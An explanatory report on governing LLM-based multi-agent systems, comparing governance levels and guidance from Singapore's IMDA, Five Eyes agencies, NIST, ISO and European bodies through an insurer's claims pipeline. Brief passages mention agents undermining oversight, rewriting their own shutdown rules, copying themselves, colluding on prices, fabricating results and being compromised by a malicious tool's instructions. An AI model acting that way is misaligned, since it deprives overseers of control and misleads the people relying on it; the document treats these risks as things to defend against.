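# Standards and practices for governing LLM-based multi-agent systems in deployment

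## What a multi-agent system is and who controls its parts

A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. In an LLM-based multi-agent system, each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Organisations use these systems to write software, process documents and answer customers. Governing such a system means deciding what its agents may do, monitoring them, intervening when something goes wrong, and answering for the outcome. This is hard even when one organisation runs every agent, and it is harder when some agents belong to someone else, because an organisation cannot inspect, reconfigure or switch off an agent it does not control.

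*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, gave this framework to the Australian government in August 2026.

### Agents

An agent is a language model together with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Suppose a customer asks where a refund has got to. The model proposes looking up the order. The surrounding software runs the lookup and returns the result to the model as text. The order number turns out not to exist, so the model proposes searching by email address instead, and the cycle goes on until there is an answer or something stops it. Reid and colleagues treat this loop as the dividing line: a system without one is not an agent, however good its model. ("Plan" is shorthand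 here. The model produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it, and the word implies nothing about understanding or intent.)

Engineers call the software that runs the loop the harness. It turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text, and it can pause the agent until a person approves the next step. The scaffold is additional software that gives the model particular tools, a memory or access to other systems. So two companies can rent the same model and end up with very different agents, one that can only search a help page and one that can issue refunds. A deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work, usually has no say in how the developer trained the model, but it has much more control over the tools and the approval steps.

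A deployer can also run many copies of one design. Each running copy, or instance, has its own context (the text available to the model at that moment) and counts as a separate agent. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An employee's scheduling assistant, for example, acts for the employee and, through the employee, for the employer. When agents controlled by different people or organisations interact, each is a counterparty agent to the other.

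### Links, handoffs and two hard cases

A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. An agent can send another a message in ordinary language, or call it as a tool by sending a request through a software interface and getting a result back. Agents can also be linked without exchanging messages, when one writes a file that another later reads.

In a handoff, one agent passes a task and its context to another, either as a paragraph or as a fixed record. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that sorts insurance claims passes the next agent a record with fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. Ordinary software can check such a record for gaps much more easily than it can check a paragraph.

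Agents form a multi-agent system only if they are linked. If a thousand employees each use a coding assistant on separate files, there are a thousand single-agent systems. If the assistants all work in one shared codebase, they are linked, because each assistant's edits become part of what the others read.

A fixed workflow lacks the loop, so it contains no agents, however many model calls it chains together. For example, a developer can chain five calls so that one extracts the figures from an invoice, the next checks them, and so on, in an order that no call can change. Using several models doesn't make a system multi-agent either. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners about 86 agent systems in production or pilot use and found that 59% coordinated more than one model. Their interviews found fairly mundane reasons for this: teams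 used a cheap model for easy subtasks, used a speech model for phone calls, or kept an old model running because a newer one might break their prompts.

Agents can form a multi-agent system without exchanging messages and without anyone intending to build one. Suppose two assistants, working for two employees, can both edit the team calendar. One books a room for ten o'clock. The other finds the slot taken and moves its own employee's meeting to eleven, which creates a clash that the first assistant resolves by moving something else. The two assistants form a multi-agent system because each one's behaviour depends on the other's. Reid and colleagues name shared calendars, documents and codebases as places where different employees' agents may already interact. To find these systems, a company would have to check which agents can write to what, because a search for messages between agents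 would miss them.

The definition now seems to cover almost any two agents in the same company, since they will share a database somewhere. This breadth seems to be only a minor problem, because the definition identifies where a link exists and leaves open how much it matters. For example, two assistants that can both reschedule meetings need far less attention than two that can both change a customer's credit limit.

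A router is harder to classify. It reads a customer's question, picks the billing specialist, passes on the whole conversation and does nothing further. If the router makes one classification and stops, it has no loop, and the system is a workflow step in front of a single agent. If it can look up the account, ask the customer something and try again, it is an agent, and the system has two. Even then, the specialist depends on the router, but the router receives nothing back. Reid and colleagues' wording supports both answers on whether this is a multi-agent system. In one place a single connection between agents is enough, but their glossary requires that each agent's behaviour can depend on the others, which this router's does not.

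The looser reading is more useful for governance, because a router that chooses wrongly sends the customer's problem to an agent with the wrong instructions and perhaps the wrong permissions. But routing is a mild case, because often only one agent is active at a time and the specialist receives the full original conversation, which leaves little room for misunderstandings between agents.

### Singular, federated and open governance

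A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents a failure, limits its effects or checks that other measures work. Who can apply a control depends on who has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of common governance, and the weakest governance relationship among a system's agents determines the system's level.

| Level | What binds the agents | Who can apply controls | Basis for trust |
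|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | It knows where each agent came from |
| Federated | Several organisations accept common rules | Each organisation for its own agents; the shared framework for what passes between them | The framework stands behind the participants |
| Open | No common authority | Each organisation for its own agents; anything wider takes collective action | Verification, or none |

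Singular governance depends on who has authority over the agents, and an organisation can have authority over agents it bought. When a vendor hosts the agent or its underlying model, Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent, so outsourcing does not by itself change the level. But an organisation can have this authority without using it. In a survey by Salesforce, which sells tools for connecting agents, only 54% of organisations had a centralised governance framework with formal oversight of what their agents can do. In the rest, one organisation may own every agent without anyone governing them as a whole.

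Reid and colleagues use "organisation" broadly to mean any unit with governing authority, down to a division or a team. Two calendar assistants in one department are under singular governance. If they belong to two divisions that each set their own rules for agents, their governance is closer to federated, even though one company pays for both.

Under federated governance, the common rules consist of an agreement and shared infrastructure. The agreement sets out what the participants owe each other, such as who bears a loss and how they settle disputes. The infrastructure, such as common message formats and identity systems, carries the interactions and enforces some of the terms. The participants can write the rules together, or a single party such as a marketplace can set them for everyone who joins. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two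 national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within one international framework. The comparison makes current multi-agent systems seem somewhat more developed than they are. Among their own examples, the agents that negotiate supplier terms for Walmart still deal with human suppliers, and the agents that book freight deal mostly with human carriers.

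In an open environment, an agent interacts with counterparties that nobody has vouched for. The deployer can keep its agent out, or confine it to a narrow job with few tools. A deployer that wants its agent to do more has to rely on voluntary standards and on public infrastructure for checking identities and reputations, which Reid and colleagues describe as largely immature. The risks add up from level to level, so an agent in an open environment can still fail in all the ways it could inside one company.

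### A claims pipeline that looks singular

Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent in the system. For example, an insurer might use three agents to handle claims. An intake agent turns what the customer sends into a structured record, a triage agent decides how urgent and complicated the claim is, and an assessment agent checks the claim against the policy and recommends a payment. The insurer writes the instructions for all three, sets their permissions and keeps their logs. If the triage agent starts misrouting storm damage claims, the insurer can change that agent the same day.

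Now a customer asks a personal agent to file the claim. The agent fills in the web form, writes the description of the accident, uploads photographs, and replies when the intake agent asks for a missing date. The insurer has changed nothing, but the system now has a fourth agent, which the insurer did not configure and whose instructions it cannot see. Reid and colleagues warn that deployers may wrongly classify a system as under singular governance because they built it for human customers or suppliers.

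The new level depends on the customer. If the customer has logged in, has agreed to terms of use and will predictably keep to them, the arrangement is federated and the insurer sets the rules. If the customer is anonymous or the insurer cannot rely on them, it is open. Either way, the insurer keeps full control of its own three agents. It can limit the intake agent's tools, require a fixed record at the first handoff, and have testers play a hostile customer's agent. It cannot directly limit the customer's agent or read that agent's logs afterwards.

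The insurer may not know that a customer is using an agent. It can offer a separate entrance for agents, but it cannot make anyone use it, and capable agents increasingly get past the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. The customer's agent may also have no live contact with the insurer's system and only draft the accident description, which the customer then pastes into the form. One agent's text still reaches another, and Reid and colleagues list claims agents that receive agent-written documents among their examples for open environments. The customer might catch an error before sending the draft, or might not read it at all.

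Reid and colleagues also hold that an organisation enters a level through its own deployment decisions. The claims pipeline does not quite fit this view. The insurer chose to accept claims from the public through a web form, but it may well have done so before agents could fill one in, and it was customers who then started using agents to file claims.

At least one similar case has been reported. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents*, a 2026 article for insurance professionals, mentions an agent that escalated a dispute with an insurance company, which then reopened its investigation. The agent was built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. A single report shows that this can happen, but not how often. It is a reason to take the example seriously, whether or not that insurer had agents of its own.

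### What organisations were running in 2026

To describe the situation in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues talked to people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and startups that supply agents. Their acknowledgements name ten people for this. These are informed practitioners, but the sample is too small to support percentages.

Organisations mostly used agents in two ways. Internal productivity agents wrote code, did research for staff and handled scheduling, where a person or a test could check the output. Customer-facing agents were tightly scoped and extracted information from documents or answered queries by following a set procedure. Deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding tools, where one agent splits a task and starts worker agents to do the pieces in parallel. Nobody in the consultations had connected agents across several business functions through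 explicit protocols, although the software company ServiceNow already sells an orchestrator meant for roughly that.

An older, broader survey fits this picture. Pan and colleagues ran it from late July to late October 2025 and found that 92.5% of the deployed systems served people rather than other software, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and caution against reading the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. The data are also more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

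More recent evidence points to growth, though how much is unclear. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, August 2026) reports a survey of 107 enterprises by the trade publication VentureBeat. About 16% of respondents put more than half of their systems in the advanced categories, which cover multi-agent pipelines and largely autonomous systems. Another 47% said that between 26 and 50% of their systems were "true orchestration", and 35% said between 1 and 25%. Respondents assessed their own systems, and the categories mix multi-agent systems with single agents that carry out many steps. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* is less optimistic. Three-quarters of the enterprise leaders Forrester spoke to said they were adopting agents, but it found only a small minority with agents in meaningful production and described multi-agent systems at scale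 as "rarer still".

iStart's *AI agents are booming, deployments are not* reports a finding by the data company Databricks that use of multi-agent systems rose 327% in four months, based on data from more than 20,000 organisations. iStart points out that the underlying report mostly gives percentages, so this is probably the least informative number as well as the most dramatic. If few systems were in use at the start, a 327% rise would still leave few in use.

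*Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, November 2026) describes how DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and how agents at the utility Duke Energy coordinate engineering simulations for planning the electrical grid. People make the final judgement in both cases. Lorica warns that most such results come from vendors or from the companies themselves. The term "agent" may also be used loosely, since a chain of 80 components could be 80 agents or one long workflow. If the descriptions are roughly accurate, large organisations now connect agents on purpose, and in greater numbers than the Australian consultations suggest. Each example stays within one line of work at one organisation, so neither contradicts the finding that agents rarely connect across business functions. None of these figures include unplanned links between agents,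 such as those made through a shared calendar or when a customer sends an agent to file a claim.

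## The principles that published guidance agrees on

A principle is a general statement of what good governance should achieve, such as "give each agent no more access than it needs", without a test for whether an organisation has achieved it. Governments and research institutes published several sets of principles for AI agents in 2025 and 2026, and the sets overlap heavily. They give the most detail on what an organisation should do with its own individual agents, less on agents that interact, and the least on agents that somebody else controls.

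### Singapore's four dimensions

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Singaporean government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is one of the most detailed guides for deployers. IMDA launched it in January 2026 and revised it in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law, in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, notes that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework groups its advice under four "dimensions".

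Under "assess and bound the risks upfront", IMDA asks deployers to work out how bad an error could be and how likely it is. An error does more damage when the agent handles sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to undo. Errors are more likely when the task is complex, or when the agent chooses its own steps or reads untrusted material from the web. In May IMDA added system complexity, such as having several agents that hand work to one another, to the factors that make errors more likely.

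The deployer then sets limits. In the insurer's claims pipeline, for example, the intake agent might be able to read the customer's documents and write one record, but have no access to payments. IMDA prefers limits enforced by ordinary software over limits written into the agent's instructions. An agent cannot use a tool that the software blocks, but it may misread or ignore an instruction not to use it. Some risk will remain, and the organisation has to decide whether that risk is tolerable.

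"Make humans meaningfully accountable" is mostly about dividing up duties. In one possible division that IMDA describes, senior leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams build and monitor the agents, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the policies and report problems. If a vendor supplies the agent, the contract should state each party's duties. IMDA also recommends that a person approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Because people tend to over-trust a system that has usually been right (automation bias), IMDA wants organisations to audit the people who approve these actions.

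The technical controls cover building, testing and running the system. Testers check whether an agent finishes its task, follows the procedure, calls the right tools and handles errors. They repeat the tests because the same input can produce different behaviour. The organisation then releases the system in stages, keeps logs, sets alerts and reviews significant changes. A new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change even if the agent's instructions stay the same.

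Finally, "enable end-user responsibility" covers the insurer's customers and its employees. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it is allowed to do and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training in how agents commonly fail. IMDA worries that employees will lose skills. If agents do all the entry-level claims work, new staff may never learn to assess a claim, and then nobody can take over when the agents stop working.

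### Where the other guidance agrees and differs

A second guide is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the US cyber security agency announced on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote it together. As security specialists, they assume in many of their recommendations that an attacker is trying to take over the agent, but they arrive at much the same practices as IMDA.

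| Topic | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the tools and data the task needs | The same, with a fresh check at each request |
| Owners | Tie each agent to a user, a department or a supervising agent | Define legal accountability and risk ownership in policy |
| Oversight in proportion to risk | A person approves high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | A person approves high-impact actions |
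| Logging | Log each step; nobody can delete the record of a failure | One log for all exchanges between agents; agents cannot write to logs |
| Staged rollout | Start with trained users, trusted tools or low-risk systems | Widen access and autonomy in steps, and reverse them after failures |
| Permitted uses | Any use whose remaining risk the organisation can tolerate | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only |
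| Interacting agents | Fixed message formats, limited shared memory, joint tests | Authenticated messages, separate roles, delegations that expire |

The largest difference is over which tasks to hand to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". IMDA sets no such limit, and its case studies include an agent that runs a payroll. The agencies' position is not completely clear, because their conclusion recommends *beginning* with low-risk tasks and they also give approval rules for high-stakes actions. A deployer who took the "only" literally would rarely need those rules. The agencies most likely mean the limit to be temporary, until security practices and standards mature, but they give no test for when that has happened.

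The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, extends the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). PPC Land, in *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), reports that Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues released the profile in February 2026 and consider traditional model-centred approaches inadequate for agents. The risks they cover include agents that undermine their own oversight, copy themselves, collude, or pass false information from one to the next.

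Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that these risks are real, but argues that the profile still relies on a model-centred design and that its controls assume the absence of the condition they are meant to address. As its title suggests, a shutdown rule is of little use if the agent can rewrite it. The Five Eyes agencies partly address this problem. They want safety rules that agents cannot override, would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and leave it to designers or operators to decide when an action needs approval. These measures only help if the agent cannot get round them, which is presumably why the agencies also recommend testing for that regularly.

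*AI Agent Governance*, a 2025 field guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes unsolved problems more than it gives instructions. It put the limit of agents' abilities at tasks of about an hour, doubling every few months, so that figure quickly went out of date. It also described the study of agent governance as in its infancy, which has remained more accurate, at least for multi-agent systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, human oversight and multi-agent stability. It describes some of the ten as better established and easier to implement, but says those for multi-agent systems and supply chains are still being researched.

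This agreement is weaker evidence that the practices work than it may appear, because these bodies read one another. IMDA cites an earlier Gradient Institute report for its multi-agent risks and thanks the institute for its help. IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies both refer readers to the threat lists of OWASP, a software security organisation. The agencies also point to the NIST framework that the Berkeley profile extends. The agreement reflects a shared professional view, based largely on experience with ordinary computer security, rather than several independent tests of whether least privilege or staged rollout prevents failures among agents.

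### What the guidance offers when agents interact

Reid and colleagues list the Singapore framework, the Five Eyes guidance and the IAPS guide as guidance on *single* agents. This seems accurate for most of what IMDA and the agencies recommend, although both also discuss interaction between agents.

IMDA added its discussion of multi-agent risks in the May revision. In one example, a customer support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Neither agent is malfunctioning, but the company may still break its promise to the customer. In another example, pricing agents from competing companies observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Researchers have studied this in simpler pricing algorithms and are now studying it in LLM-based agents.

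IMDA's guidance covers risks more fully than controls. Its sample controls for interactions between agents are fixed message formats instead of free text, and limits on shared memory. Neither would resolve the refund conflict. IMDA also recommends testing agents together, which might reveal the conflict before customers encounter it, but someone would still have to decide which agent should take priority. Reid and colleagues conclude more generally that some failures do not come from any single agent, so governance has to cover the whole system.

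The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical failure in a system of planning, retrieval and execution agents. A small coordination flaw makes the agents repeatedly replan and hand over vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some steps fail, agents produce made-up results, and downstream agents accept these as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which returns instructions that compromise another agent.

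The agencies recommend authenticating every message between agents, separating the agents' roles, and applying strict controls at each handoff. Authentication would do little about the early part of this failure, since the made-up results come from genuine agents. Controls at the handoffs look more promising if they check the content of a message as well as its sender.

Published guidance covers counterparty agents least. IMDA notes that outcomes become harder to test when agents cross organisational boundaries. It recommends contracts and disclosures, which suit a vendor but not an unknown party. The agencies recommend refusing access to any agent not listed in a trusted registry. The insurer could do this at a dedicated entry point for agents, but not easily at its public web form.

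### What "meaningfully accountable" leaves undecided

Suppose the insurer lets its assessment agent pay small claims without asking anyone, and names the head of claims as the accountable human. It has arguably now followed the principle. At least seven choices remain:

- Does the head of claims answer for the whole pipeline, or does each agent have its own owner? If the intake agent drops a date and the triage agent then misroutes the claim, two owners can each blame the other. IMDA also allows an organisation to tie an agent's identity to a department or a supervising agent, and neither of these is a person.
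- Which payments need approval? IMDA gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that may need it, but elsewhere describes a set-up in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. It doesn't suggest an amount. A limit of $500 per claim would also do nothing to stop ten thousand wrong payments of $400.
- Does refusing a claim need approval? The insurer can reverse a refusal easily enough, but a customer who never appeals never gets the money.
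- What does the reviewer see? IMDA recommends short, clear requests over long logs. But a reviewer who sees only the intake agent's summary cannot notice what the summary left out.
- How carefully must the reviewer look? IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent, because a low rate may mean that they approve everything. It may also mean that the agent is usually right.
- What happens when no reviewer is available? IMDA suggests denying the action by default. After a large storm, this could leave thousands of people waiting for money to repair their homes.
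- Can the accountable person stop the system? If the head of claims needs another director's permission to switch off the assessment agent, she is accountable for something she does not control.

These gaps are reasonable, because IMDA writes for banks, recruiters and software companies, and no single payment limit would suit them all. But the gaps also mean that two insurers can follow the same principle and run very different systems. One might check every payment and the other one in a thousand, and an outsider couldn't tell from the principle alone whether either is doing enough.

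### Can organisations manage agents as they manage people?

Much of this advice would be familiar to anyone who has managed staff. Reid and colleagues argue that for some parts of multi-agent governance, organisations can extend what they already do with people and suppliers. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Organisations have long had to coordinate people and suppliers who are imperfect.
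2. They do so partly by giving each role only the permissions it needs, stopping any one person from both starting and approving a consequential action, keeping audit trails, and vetting suppliers.
3. These practices work by restricting and recording what someone can do, and they do not depend on that someone being human.
4. An agent is also an imperfect worker, and it acts through permissions that its organisation can set.
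5. So organisations can extend these practices to agents and do not need to reinvent them.

Reid and colleagues do not state premise 3, but the argument depends on it, and most of the objections they later raise count against it.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) similarly compares taking on an agent to taking on an employee. In both cases the organisation assesses capabilities, assigns responsibilities, grants access, defines supervision, and adjusts the role as trust develops. The Forum limits the comparison to structure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, and they prefer to extend organisations' existing IT security practices. Both views have some merit, since an agent has a role and permissions like an employee, and versions and bugs like other software.

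Speed is one obvious difference between agents and people. An assessor who misreads a policy clause might get a dozen claims wrong before a colleague notices, while an agent could get thousands wrong, and other agents may already have acted on the results. Reid and colleagues reply that oversight has to shift towards guardrails and other controls that can keep up. The insurer could, for instance, cap total payments per hour. This is a good reply, but it moves away from the analogy with managing staff, because a cap is closer to engineering. A cap also catches only failures that look unusual, so it wouldn't stop an agent from paying normal amounts at a normal rate to the wrong people.

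Copies of the same agent can also fail together, because they share any flaws in its design. Reid and colleagues think nothing similar happens among independently minded employees. That is probably a little too strong, since employees who follow the same faulty manual make the same mistake, though one of them may well notice and complain. This problem weakens the separation of duties most. If one copy proposes a payment and another approves it, the second may well approve the first one's mistakes.

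The Five Eyes agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, but this is a much weaker safeguard if the agents share a model and instructions. A person, or ordinary software that compares the payment with the policy limit, would be a more independent check. One advantage of copies is that the insurer can correct all of them at once, which it could not do with 500 human assessors.

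Another difficulty is that an agent instance may run for only a few minutes and be gone before anyone finds its error, whereas an employee is usually still there months later to explain a mistake. The usual solution is to attach the record to something that lasts longer. IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity, issued and tracked by a central system. Organisations similarly keep temporary staff's access records after their passes expire. This should work for the insurer's own agents, as long as people can read the records. Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents can drift beyond what humans understand, which is another reason to require fixed message formats. For a customer's agent, someone other than the insurer probably holds any lasting record.

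The objection about sanctions is the hardest to answer. An insurer can dismiss an employee or drop a supplier, and that possibility affects how both behave. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability do not apply to agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which applies the economics and law of agency to AI, also finds it unclear how anyone could fine an agent or subject it to social disapproval. The standard reply is to hold the people and organisations behind the agent responsible. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and its guardrails. *Governing AI Agents* proposes allocating liability among those who design, operate and use the agent. Both proposals would give the insurer a reason to configure its agents carefully, but neither directly affects an agent that is already running.

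This matters because organisations often give staff more access than they need and rely on judgement and the fear of getting caught to prevent misuse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of what can go wrong when an agent has such access. An organisation lets an update agent write to almost any file on company devices. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, whereas a human technician with the same access would probably have asked why the logs had to be removed.

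An organisation that copies an employee's permissions to an agent in the same role will often give the agent too much access. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not grant an agent more access than they have themselves. This makes more sense as an upper limit than as a starting point, because a human's access relies so much on human judgement.

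## Which standards exist and how mature they are

An outsider can't tell from a principle such as least privilege whether an insurer has done enough. A standard is a published specification or set of requirements, agreed through a recognised or open process, that is meant to let someone check what an organisation does. In December 2026, no finished standard of this kind seemed to deal specifically with interacting agents, apart from protocols for how agents exchange messages. Several public bodies had drafts or proposals. The most detailed finished requirements came from a private company that also sells insurance for agents.

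### Seven kinds of document

People use the word "standard" for anything from a list of risks to a statute. The differences matter to a deployer, who can comply with some of these documents and can only take advice from others. The limit on what an agent may do looks different in each kind:

- A principle, such as least privilege, states only the goal.
- A guidance document offers advice on reaching the goal, and readers adapt it. The Singaporean and Five Eyes documents are guidance. Regulators write guidance too: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework in 2026 that its examiners can use to evaluate banks' AI, including agents.
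- A technical specification fixes how software behaves, down to the format of a message. OAuth 2.0, which lets one program act on a person's behalf in another, is an example. It shows programmers how to issue a permission, but not how much to permit.
- A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, including its policies, roles and reviews. An auditor checks whether the organisation has a process for deciding what its agents may do.
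- A control catalogue lists individual safeguards for organisations to choose from. The Secure Controls Framework has 1,534 of them. One covers agents' tool calls and names four measures: checking the format of each call, limiting the rate of calls, restricting access and validating the output.
- A certification scheme lays down who checks an organisation, against which requirements, and who issues the certificate.
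- A law creates duties that a state can enforce, as the EU's AI Act does.

One document can belong to several kinds, and a voluntary one can become hard to refuse. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers put in their contracts. A bank that ignores one may therefore have to explain why.

Regulators can also leave agents out of their guidance without changing who is responsible for them. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, note that US bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI, in a footnote, from their April 2026 guidance on managing models. The regulators still hold each bank responsible for governing these systems.

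### Six tests of maturity

A document can be finished and still useless for a claims pipeline, or well suited to one and still a draft. Six tests separate these cases:

1. Does it cover interacting agents expressly? A rule about "AI systems" applies to the insurer's pipeline, but gives nobody a reason to look at the handoffs.
2. Is it final? A deployer who builds to a draft may have to rebuild.
3. Are its requirements testable? Two competent people who examine the same system should usually reach the same verdict.
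4. Does someone independent check compliance? The checker should not be the deployer, and ideally should not profit from a pass.
5. Have many organisations adopted it? Wide use lets a buyer compare suppliers, though it does not show that the requirements are good ones.
6. Is there evidence that following it reduces harm?

The last test is much harder than the others. If the insurer's wrong payments fall by a third in the year after it adopts a standard, the cause may instead be that the model improved or that the insurer moved difficult claims back to its staff. Better evidence would come from comparing similar deployers that did and did not adopt the standard, or from running one pipeline with and without the required controls. No published study seems to have done either for the documents below.

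### What the US government has produced

An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" for the same technology. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which leads its work on agents, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST set out three lines of work: helping industry develop standards and keeping the US influential in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. NIST promised guidelines and "further deliverables" without saying which or when. According to the initiative's page, *AI Agent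 Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST would look for gaps and publish voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, so even if the plan succeeds, the standards themselves will probably come from outside NIST.

The initiative also has a geopolitical purpose. NIST wrote of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", and *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), from the think tank FDD, presented the launch as a response to China. Such competition is a reason to standardise early, even if no one yet knows which practices work.

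In the spring NIST mostly collected opinions, through a request for information on agent security, a concept paper on identity and a series of listening sessions. What it has published since then is preparatory, and not all of it belongs to the initiative:

- On agent identity, it has run a series of blog posts, among them Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).
- On incidents, it issued ten voluntary practices with two other agencies in October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.
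- In November it reported on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists updated incident guidelines and a clearer split of duties between developers, deployers and users as *future* work.
- Also in November, it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). This has little to do with agents that hand work to one another.

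None of these is a finished standard for agents, and industry may produce one first through self-regulation. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the US government may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If those leaders are mainly frontier model developers, a deployer such as the insurer may have little influence over the standards.

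The most relevant American project for multi-agent systems is a set of overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. For example, the catalogue has a control for least privilege. An overlay for multi-agent systems could explain what that control requires when a triage agent passes a claim to an assessment agent, including whether the assessment agent may read everything the triage agent could.

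NIST proposed five overlays in August 2025, including separate ones for single agents and multi-agent systems. It evidently thinks that interaction between agents needs its own selection of controls. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed all five use cases as "proposed" when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. It has an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January, but no draft for either kind of agent system.

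A finished overlay would also leave some problems unsolved, because NIST designed the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. In IMDA's example, a support agent offers a refund that the revenue agent blocks. This conflict doesn't involve stolen, corrupted or lost information, so an overlay would probably not prevent or resolve it.

NIST has made more progress on vocabulary. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them, with a focus on agentic systems and a new index of attacks on agents. Comments close on 18 December. NIST wants the taxonomy to inform later standards by giving people a common language, which is useful because two testers who use "hijacking" for different attacks cannot compare their results. However, the taxonomy gives deployers no requirements to meet, and it covers attacks,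 while many failures between agents happen without an attacker.

### ISO, Europe and China

ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the best-known AI standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. An organisation that wants a certificate decides which of its activities the certificate will cover, writes an AI policy, assigns roles, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects what it finds. An outside certification body then checks that it does these things. Large vendors, including Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, hold certificates.

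The security specialist Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 targets the management system rather than the behaviour of agents. For the claims pipeline, an auditor would ask whether the insurer assessed the risks and acted on the results. If the insurer assessed each agent but overlooked the handoffs, an alert auditor might object, but could not cite a requirement about handoffs because the standard has none.

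ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001, defined "AI agent" in its 2022 vocabulary as any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This definition is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner, and it does not distinguish the insurer's agents from much older kinds of software.

ISO's list of new proposals for August 2026 includes a "Governance Framework for Managing Agent Trustworthiness" from its committee on blockchain and distributed ledgers, though the title doesn't specify AI agents. The proposal was at the ballot stage, with voting due to end on 30 October, and has a 36-month timeframe. If members approved it and the committee kept to schedule, the standard would arrive in late 2029.

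The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 does the writing, for "harmonised" standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard centres on risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights.

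The Commission asked for standards on ten topics, including risk management, record keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, but not interaction between agents. CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline, released a draft on quality management for public comment that October, and then aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. These standards could still help with multi-agent systems. A requirement to keep logs, for example, applies to them as well as to single models, though the insurer would have to work out alone what a good log of a handoff contains.

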